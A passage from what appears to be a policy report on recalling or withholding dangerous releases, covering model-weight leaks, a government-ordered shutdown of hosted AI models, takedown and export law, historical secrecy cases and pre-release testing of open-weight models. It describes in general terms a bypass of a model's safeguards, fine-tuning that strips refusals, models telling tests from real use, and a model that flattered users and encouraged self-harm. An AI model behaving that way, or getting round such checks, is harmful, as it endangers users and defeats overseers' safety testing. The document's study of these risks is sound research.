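An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code, in February 2025, and Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down, according to Fortune (2026). In a complaint to GitHub, Anthropic (2025) named well over a hundred forks, and GitHub acted against all 438 repositories in the network. That earlier leak attracted less attention, and the takedown may have worked better, or people may have kept their copies to themselves.

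### The June 2026 shutdown

The withdrawal that worked also involved Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 it released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with the same underlying weights. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

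Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most users had no access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again on 1 July.

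The shutdown was quick because the weights had never left Anthropic and its cloud partners. Anthropic only had to stop answering requests. It had no need to persuade users to delete copies, and it could contact the few companies hosting the model that evening. In contrast, anyone who had finished downloading WizardLM-2 could keep running it without Microsoft's help.

Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could also change the model's safeguards while the model was offline. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Every later request had to pass through it, whereas users of an open-weight model can ignore an update.

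In this report's terms, the shutdown was not a recall, because users had never held the weights. It ended a service but could not withdraw the answers people had already received. Those answers can matter because a competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The order also did not remove the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect.

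People who build on a model may see the possibility of a shutdown as a defect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that 25 companies signed a letter defending open-weight AI in July, and that others joined them over the following weekend. Anthropic had not signed, but Constantin argues that it had made much the same case on its own behalf in June. A hospital or a business that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government decides. This is a benefit of open weights, but it also means that a dangerous release cannot be recalled.

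### How far the law reaches

Meta and Anthropic both relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that gives websites a strong incentive to remove material quickly once a copyright owner complains, even if the owner has not gone to court. This makes it a powerful tool against large, law-abiding hosts. By Jenkins' account of GitHub's own figures, the site received 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

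The multiplication comes from how GitHub handles forks. Under the policy described in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, an owner must investigate and name each fork it wants removed, because forks can differ greatly from the original. The notices from Meta and Anthropic show how owners avoid this requirement in large cases. If a network has more than 100 repositories and the owner alleges that all or most of the forks infringe equally, GitHub treats the complaint as covering all of them. The owner can then act within hours, but risks mistakes like those in the Claude Code case.

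A takedown notice works only if its recipient acts on it, so it is of little use against a torrent shared among thousands of home computers, or a host in a country whose courts ignore American copyright. The notice also has to be about copyright. A company that has granted a permissive licence has given up most of its claim, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, since an automatic process produces them.

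Export controls, by contrast, restrict who may receive a technology. The June directive was a letter from the US Commerce Department telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreign nationals could use its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the power to require one. The department's rules treat giving source code to a foreign national as an export, but a user of a hosted model sees neither code nor weights. At least one company sued. The controls were lifted a week later, although the department kept the right to reimpose them, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

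Handing over weights probably counts as releasing a technology, so the American government's legal case would be stronger for a file than for a hosted service. But American export rules exempt widely published software, so the government has its clearest authority just before a release and may lose it just after. AsiaOne reported that China's draft controls of October 2026 would also exempt AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

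Such exemptions protect the free circulation of published information. They also reflect the fact that a licence requirement must apply to someone who controls the item. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One such chokepoint is a developer that has not yet uploaded its weights.

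### Files that do disappear

Many web pages have been less durable than WizardLM-2. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled almost a million pages from the Common Crawl archive and found that 38% of those from 2013 were no longer accessible at their old addresses in October 2023. Most of these pages disappeared without anyone hunting down copies, because their owners stopped paying for a server, reorganised a site or lost interest.

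The vanished pages in Pew's study are evidence that not everything posted online stays there for ever, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that a release can be recalled. Pew could study them only because an archive had recorded them. A page may disappear from its address while a copy remains in a collection that few people think to search. The sample would not have included pages that vanished without any copy.

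Models that nobody copied have presumably vanished in the same way. Many models on Hugging Face attract hardly any downloads, so if the owner deletes one, there may be no copies left. If people download a model independently of one another at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that nobody has taken a copy after t hours is e^(−λt). For an obscure model with one download a week, there is a 98% chance that no outsider has it after three hours online. The surviving copy of WizardLM-2 was getting about 13 downloads an hour in July 2026. At that rate, the chance is below 4% after fifteen minutes and effectively zero after three hours. The site's counter may include repeat and automated downloads, but demand was probably higher on launch day than two years later.

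An owner who notices a mistake at once should therefore still delete the file, especially if few people are looking for it, but should not announce the deletion in advance. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, said that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Some users had made pornography with these models without the subjects' consent. The site gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised to archive them, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Some might have disappeared if Civitai had removed them without warning.

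### What the records leave out

Successful withdrawals are the least likely to reach the news. A company that deletes a file before anyone notices has every reason to keep quiet, and nobody else knows it happened. Some of the thousands of takedown notices GitHub receives each year must have led to the removal of the last public copy of something, but the public archive of those notices does not record which copies remained on people's disks. The famous cases also involve products that many developers badly wanted, which made copying more likely.

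Copies are hard to count even in those cases. The number of repositories is a poor measure of the number of holders, since one person may have several repositories and another may have none but keep the file on a memory stick. The odds of a complete recall therefore can't be calculated from these records, because they don't show the rate of compliance. They are more useful for showing that a recall failed, since a single surviving copy is enough. WizardLM-2 is the clearest example, as its withdrawn weights were still online more than two years later.

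None of these files was plainly catastrophic in the wrong hands, either. People might delete a truly dangerous model out of conscience or fear of prosecution, and governments would probably use stronger measures than copyright notices to find it. But some holders, the ones who mattered most, would have stronger reasons to keep it.

| Release | What got out | Time in the open | Attempt to withdraw it | What remained |
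|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Weights of four models | About 17 days from the torrent to the notice | Meta sent copyright notices; GitHub acted against 403 repositories | The full model, still available to anyone in June 2023 according to two senators |
| WizardLM-2 | Weights of two models | A few hours | Microsoft's team deleted its own upload | A re-upload with 9,808 downloads in a month in 2026 |
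| Claude Code | About 512,000 lines of source code | Hours before copies spread | Anthropic pulled the update and sent a copyright complaint; GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, and Anthropic then narrowed the complaint to 97 | A rewrite in another language, and reportedly copies on decentralised platforms |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use of hosted models, without the weights | Three days | A US export directive led Anthropic to switch both off | Answers that users had already received; most users had no access until 1 July |

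## Case records: dangerous findings that were withheld or shared with a few

Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic tried to get files back after outsiders had copied them. Scientists have sometimes acted before a dangerous finding could spread, by keeping it to themselves or telling only a few people. Their secrets have lasted from a week to several years.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing measurements of those neutrons. Several agreed, but as in the unilateralist's curse, the group most willing to publish decided for everyone. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results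 that March and April, and the Americans then released theirs.

A second attempt went better, because by 1940 Europe was at war. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission before printing them. It started late, and in June 1940 the *Physical Review* still published the discovery of element 93, neptunium, which dismayed British physicists. But papers on plutonium that reached the journal in early 1941 were not published until 1946. They carried their original dates of receipt, so the authors still got credit for being first.

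Withholding a finding may have misled German physicists. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite, which is fairly cheap, would work in a reactor. The Germans made their own measurement, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, since the German programme had many other problems.

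Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign scientists' responses to a discovery he had published two years before. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American and British physicists. He concluded from this gap that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the subject, so we can't tell how much his letter mattered.

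The censorship kept the details from the public for about five years, though spies passed many of them to Moscow well before that. The American government ended much of the secrecy itself in August 1945, when it dropped two bombs and, within days, published an official history of the project.

### The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

By the 1960s everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked, but much about their design was still secret. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how much those secrets would hinder the next country that wanted a bomb, the "Nth country". In 1964 it hired two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. One of them later left, and the laboratory replaced him.

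The physicists could not carry out experiments, so they described the ones they needed in writing, and experienced designers worked out what the results would have been and sent them back. The physicists chose the harder of the two approaches used in the war, partly because the easier one seemed too simple to impress anybody. After about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

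Of the historical cases, this comes closest to a controlled test of rediscovery, and it suggests that people without access to the secrets could then work out the basic design in a few person-years. But the laboratory's answers to the participants' questions may have steered them away from mistakes, and a country working alone would have had to do the experiments itself. The test also provides little evidence about the tacit knowledge needed to build the device, because nobody built it. The laboratory kept the report classified, and the government released a heavily censored version only in 2003.

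### *The Progressive*, 1979

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear policy. In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing his account. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

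Judge Robert Warren granted the order, the first of its kind in an American federal court on grounds of nuclear secrecy. He reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

The secrecy lasted just over six months. In May a researcher found reports with similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer angered by the case, ran a contest for the first hydrogen bomb design that the government would classify. He wrote a long letter to a senator explaining how he thought the bomb worked. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

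Without the lawsuit, Hansen would probably not have written his letter, and far fewer people would have heard of Morland's article. As far as anyone knows, no country has used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. The judge may have been right about how much was at stake, but he could only bar one magazine from publishing.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with a confirmed infection. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers reporting that they had made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers.

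In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that both papers be published without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would give those details to public health scientists who needed them. The board had no power to censor, but *Nature* and *Science* agreed to wait. In January the researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research, which they later extended to a year.

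The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish a revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his. The revised papers clarified some points, including that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard more about how the findings might help people watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February had already favoured full publication after a delay.

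Another reason was that nobody had managed to set up the restricted access that the December plan depended on. Officials would have had to decide who needed the details and how to stop recipients from passing them on, while complying with export and freedom-of-information laws. Without such a system, a censored paper would have kept the details from health officials in countries where the virus was circulating.

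Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June, after a delay of about half a year. The delay ended because the people who controlled the papers changed their minds. Fouchier had already presented his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so his competitors knew it could be done.

### The Paraphrase Project, 2025

A later biological case had both a fix and a working system of managed access. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this software. They used freely available AI protein design tools to rewrite the sequences of proteins of concern, much as a plagiarist might reword an essay to avoid detection. The software missed thousands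 of the rewritten versions.

The Microsoft-led team told the makers of the screening software in confidence and worked with them on a repair. The work began in 2023, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the makers had begun using the improved software. Wittmann and colleagues report that the repair greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals, though about 3% of those still got past. All the tests were on computers, and nobody made the proteins to see whether they worked.

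The paper describes the weakness and the repair in general terms and leaves out the sequences. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps the sensitive data and code and vets anyone who asks for them. This is close to what the advisory board had wanted in 2012, but it was easier to do because the data mainly interest people who build or test screening software, while thousands of flu researchers and health officials had a plausible claim to the H5N1 details.

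### Google's secret circuits, 2026

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic and nearly all cryptocurrency. A bitcoin owner signs a payment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. No quantum computer that large exists yet. Researchers estimate what such an attack would require by counting logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

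On 30 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that they had greatly reduced the quantum computing resources needed for the attack. They had designed two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The previous best design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. They estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

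Google published its estimate of the resources a quantum attack on cryptocurrency would need, but withheld the circuits for carrying it out. In Babbush and Neven (2026), *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, two Google managers say the company talked to the American government before publishing, and urge other researchers to do the same. The estimate had to be public because people who think an attack is far off may delay preparing for it. But an unsupported estimate from a company with a stake in quantum computing might look like scaremongering, so Google also published a zero-knowledge proof.

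A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a small program that adds two secret numbers. Somebody runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a mathematical certificate that the program ran and gave that answer. Anyone can check the certificate, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

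In Google's case the secret input was a circuit. The program tested the circuit on about 9,000 random problems, counted its qubits and gates, and stopped if it found a mistake. It generated the problems from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so that Google could not choose ones the circuit happened to get right. The tests covered only one step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the computation.

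Two weeks later Trail of Bits, an American security company, published its own proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it. The proof exploited flaws in the checking program that let a circuit hide its gates from the counter and break rules that a real quantum computer has to obey. It did not show a better attack. Google repaired the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version of the paper on 15 April. Their claims about the circuits still held. But readers who had trusted the first proof had been trusting Google's programming, and Google could have forged the proof without anyone knowing. The flaws came to light because Google had published the checking program in full.

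### How the circuits came out

The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher posted a full description of circuits with similar costs, along with the code to build and test them. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, used about 1.5% more qubits than Google and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. These are the figures for a single point addition:

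| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The whole attack takes 28 such additions plus some table lookups. Schrottenloher's formula gives a total of about 72 million or 58 million gates for the French circuits, and 81 million or 64 million for Google's. Google's published figures of 90 million and 70 million are upper limits.

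Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that the team had already revealed the key idea in an earlier paper about a different quantum algorithm that needs the same kind of multiplication. Anyone who read the team's previous work closely could work out the circuits, as Schrottenloher did. To keep them secret for longer, Google would have had to withhold the earlier paper too, and perhaps any later work that used the same idea.

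Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish such results openly. He argues that announcing a result without the details attracts people to the problem, and that they work faster because they know it has a solution. Anyone willing to use violence also learns whom to threaten for the secret, a danger that would be much greater if a suitable quantum computer already existed.

An open contest soon went further than either paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to improve the point-addition circuit. Each entry that passed an automatic check became public for others to build on. By 26 July the contestants had cut the product of qubits and gates to less than half of Google's figure. The contest task was somewhat easier than the step in the real attack, but a version adapted for the attack needed only 1,162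 qubits and 1.7 million gates. In November *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs for the whole attack with 25 to 28 million gates, well under half of Google's lower figure, though with more qubits than Google's smallest circuit.

Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to the contest. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest paper. Keeping the circuit secret may therefore have led to better public attacks sooner than publishing it would have, although competitors could also have improved on a published circuit.

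### How long a secret lasts once people know of it

A very similar case in 2017 ended even faster. Czech and other researchers found that the chip maker Infineon used a faulty method to generate cryptographic keys. They told the company in February and kept the flaw from the public for eight months. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) records that they announced the flaw on 16 October but withheld the paper explaining the attack until a conference on 2 November, to give people time to change their keys.

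In *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange describe how they rebuilt the attack from the announcement alone, and they treat this as a case study in how little a limited disclosure conceals. The work took them about a week part-time, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), and they finished before the paper on the attack came out. Meanwhile, Estonia was still working out how exposed it was, and decided to update the certificates on 760,000 national identity cards.

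The flaw stayed out of public view for eight months while hardly anyone knew there was a secret, but only about a week once that was widely known. Google's circuits fit this pattern less closely. Gidney made his improvement around the middle of 2025, and nobody else published anything like it until after the announcement the following March. But outsiders had the hint in Google's earlier paper for only a few months before the announcement. A group in China also posted a related result within days of Google's paper, which suggests that others were already getting close.

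Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher in Texas, had predicted the outcome at the start of April. He wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the circuit now that they knew it existed. The news had first reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in Britain in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish. Cryptographers he respected objected strongly to the comparison. They told him their field had decades of experience with this question and the answer was to publish.

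The cryptographers' experience mostly concerns problems that many skilled people are ready to work on and can test on a computer. Someone who rediscovers an attack on a code can quickly check whether it works. Rediscovering a biological finding may take months in a laboratory with the right animals and permits, and far fewer people could do it. We should therefore expect biological secrets to last longer on average, but it is hard to say how long, because a rediscoverer who keeps quiet leaves no record.

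### What a delay is worth

Delay is useful if somebody repairs the weakness before the secret gets out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repair takes six months and makes the finding harmless. Attackers who learn of the finding before then have a 20% chance of doing 100 units of damage, so the expected damage is 20 units. Each month of secrecy does 1 unit of harm because other researchers cannot use the finding.

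If the secret lasts the full six months, keeping it prevents 20 units of expected damage and does 6 units of harm, a net gain of 14 over publishing at once. If someone else publishes the finding after two months, attackers get it before the weakness is repaired, so the expected damage is still 20 units and the secrecy has added 2 units of harm. Secrecy also adds harm without preventing the damage if it lasts for years while nobody works on a repair.

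The calculation can allow for uncertainty about how long a secret will last. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% each month, the secret has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of lasting six months, and secrecy gains roughly 9 units on average. If announcing that a finding is being withheld raises the monthly chance to 40%, the chance of lasting six months falls below 5%, and secrecy loses about 1.5 units on average. With these numbers, keeping completely quiet would be the best option, followed by publishing at once and then by announcing that a finding is being withheld.

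The example assumes that the damage is all or nothing. If attackers would instead do a little damage every month until the repair is complete, each month of secrecy helps, even if the secret gets out before then. But a repair must be under way, because otherwise secrecy only postpones the damage.

An announcement may also be the only way to start the repair. The Paraphrase Project could keep quiet because a handful of companies make the screening software, and it could reach them all in confidence. That isn't possible with elliptic-curve cryptography, because millions of people and companies have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Google's own target for the switch is 2029. Two months of secrecy covers very little of that time, so I find Gidney's conclusion more convincing than the policy his employer announced.

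Google lost little by trying secrecy, because the attack also needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. The lack of such a computer gives users more time than the secrecy did, but it won't help everyone. Babbush and colleagues estimate that over 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old type of address that exposes the public key. Many of the owners have probably lost their private keys, so they cannot protect their coins in the usual way, by moving them to a safer address.

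Companies have also begun to use managed access to AI models so that repairs can be made before release. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding software flaws, from general release and gave it to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. At that rate, partners can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

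Trump and colleagues want similar pauses for AI models with hazardous biological abilities, but they argue that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix something. A White House order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days of voluntary government access before a release. Trump and colleagues think a fixed period suits software better than biology, where a pause should end when specific work is done, such as updating the screening of DNA orders. They also worry that if early access goes only to large firms and friendly governments, it will miss many of the hospitals and laboratories that would have to deal with an outbreak, and may protect a developer's business more than the public.

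### Biosecurity Data Levels

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would restrict certain data before anyone can train a model on them. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, call for limits on a narrow set of data about pathogens. Their reasoning is that an AI model trained on biological data learns mainly what the data contain. A companion paper by an overlapping team, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

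| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals behave, including which species they infect | Proof of identity and standing |
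| 3 | What makes viruses spread among people, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening of the user beforehand |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system instead of receiving a copy of the data. The system would run the programs and release only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example in England's OpenSAFELY system. This keeps the number of data holders small. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since those weights could carry much of the same information.

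The rules would apply only to new data. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif argues that trying to remove data already on the internet would probably be futile, and would harm the research and health systems that depend on them. Most of the data needed for future models do not exist yet, so they can still be controlled.

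Some evidence suggests that leaving out data limits what a model can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded certain viral data from training, and both models did worse at tasks involving those viruses. But when other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it recovered some of the missing ability. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that the safeguard works but may not survive further training. If the data are public, anyone can add back what a developer left out, so the proposal tries to control the data themselves.

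Bloomfield and colleagues admit their levels are partly guesswork. They assume models need laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to predict dangerous properties. Some models already make useful predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision. The plan would also need every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules, because one public copy anywhere would defeat it.

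The main objection is that such limits could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers what would have happened if the rules had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells. Vaccine makers were using such work to choose their designs before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The paper *From capability uplift to capability governance* warns more generally that broad restrictions may hold back tools people need in an outbreak.

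Supporters reply that the restrictions are narrow. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, the *Science* proposal's senior author, gives an estimate of 1% for the share of biological data affected. Pannu told Axios, for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that legitimate researchers should have access and that her concern is anonymous, untraceable downloads. Under the companion paper's scheme, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Governments would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

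This answers most of the objection, since the rules would hardly affect scientists working on crops or cancer. It works less well in the first weeks of a pandemic, when the restricted 1% may be the data that matter most. The blog post, otherwise favourable to the proposal, points out that a panel would have to decide whether to lift the limits before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Researchers who already had approval could continue, so the delay would mainly affect newcomers, of whom there were a great many in 2020.

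A rule that released the data automatically, for example at the first confirmed spread between people, would be faster than a panel. It would also release them in some outbreaks that soon died out, and the board could not make them secret again.

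## Controlled tests: whether a model can be made safe enough to release for good

Limits on data apply before training, but a developer can also test a finished model before deciding whether to release it. The test matters more if the weights will be public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which people have since downloaded more than three million times in a month.

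Tests of an open-weight model have to cover anything people might do with the file for as long as copies exist, whereas tests of a hosted model only have to hold until the next update, when the developer can patch whatever the testers missed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may not have tried hard enough. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

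### Training a model towards misuse

Developers of open models used to report how often a model refused harmful requests, but this is a poor measure of safety when anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an altered version could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training copies of the model for misuse in biology and hacking, then measuring what the copies could do. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

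Further training easily brought the refusal rate close to zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The released version had scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. After the extra training, it beat the experts' baseline of about 20%, an ability that tests of the released version alone would have missed.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On another set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a leading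 open-weight model from DeepSeek.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but it did not clearly improve on professional-level ones. It failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless the testers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and stopping too soon, which had little to do with hacking.

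OpenAI released the model after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed the method beforehand and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of the six it considered urgent. The sixth was to state clearly what result would count as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came.

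The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result, which a malicious user could get for free.

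For a permanent release, the attacker's budget assumed in a test will also become outdated. If, for illustration, the cost of a given amount of training halves every two years, an attack that costs a million dollars today will cost about 31,000 dollars in ten years, and the file will be the same. By then, however, an attacker will probably have much better models to choose from, and defenders will have had ten years to prepare for this one. The risk from an old file is therefore likely to peak and then decline, but a test at release cannot show when.

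Other developers have since run tests of this kind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model from Meta, covers chemical and biological risks, including private tests of tasks close to real weapons work. It concludes that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations of its Inkling models, brought in four outside organisations and tested altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered versions offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models provided. This was a milder test than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines trained its versions to comply with harmful requests but did not report training them to be better at harmful tasks.

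### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker cannot recover it just by removing the refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full collection of text for one model, and for others they first removed documents that might teach dangerous biology.

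The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The other version passed those documents to a small AI classifier, which decided which ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers then asked the models about biology related to weapons, using questions that were harmless in themselves. An existing multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not suffer.

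They then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models gained some of the missing knowledge, but after 10,000 training steps they still had much less of it than the unfiltered model. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips. At three or four dollars an hour per chip, it would cost little more than 100 dollars, so the test doesn't show whether the models would resist an attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget.

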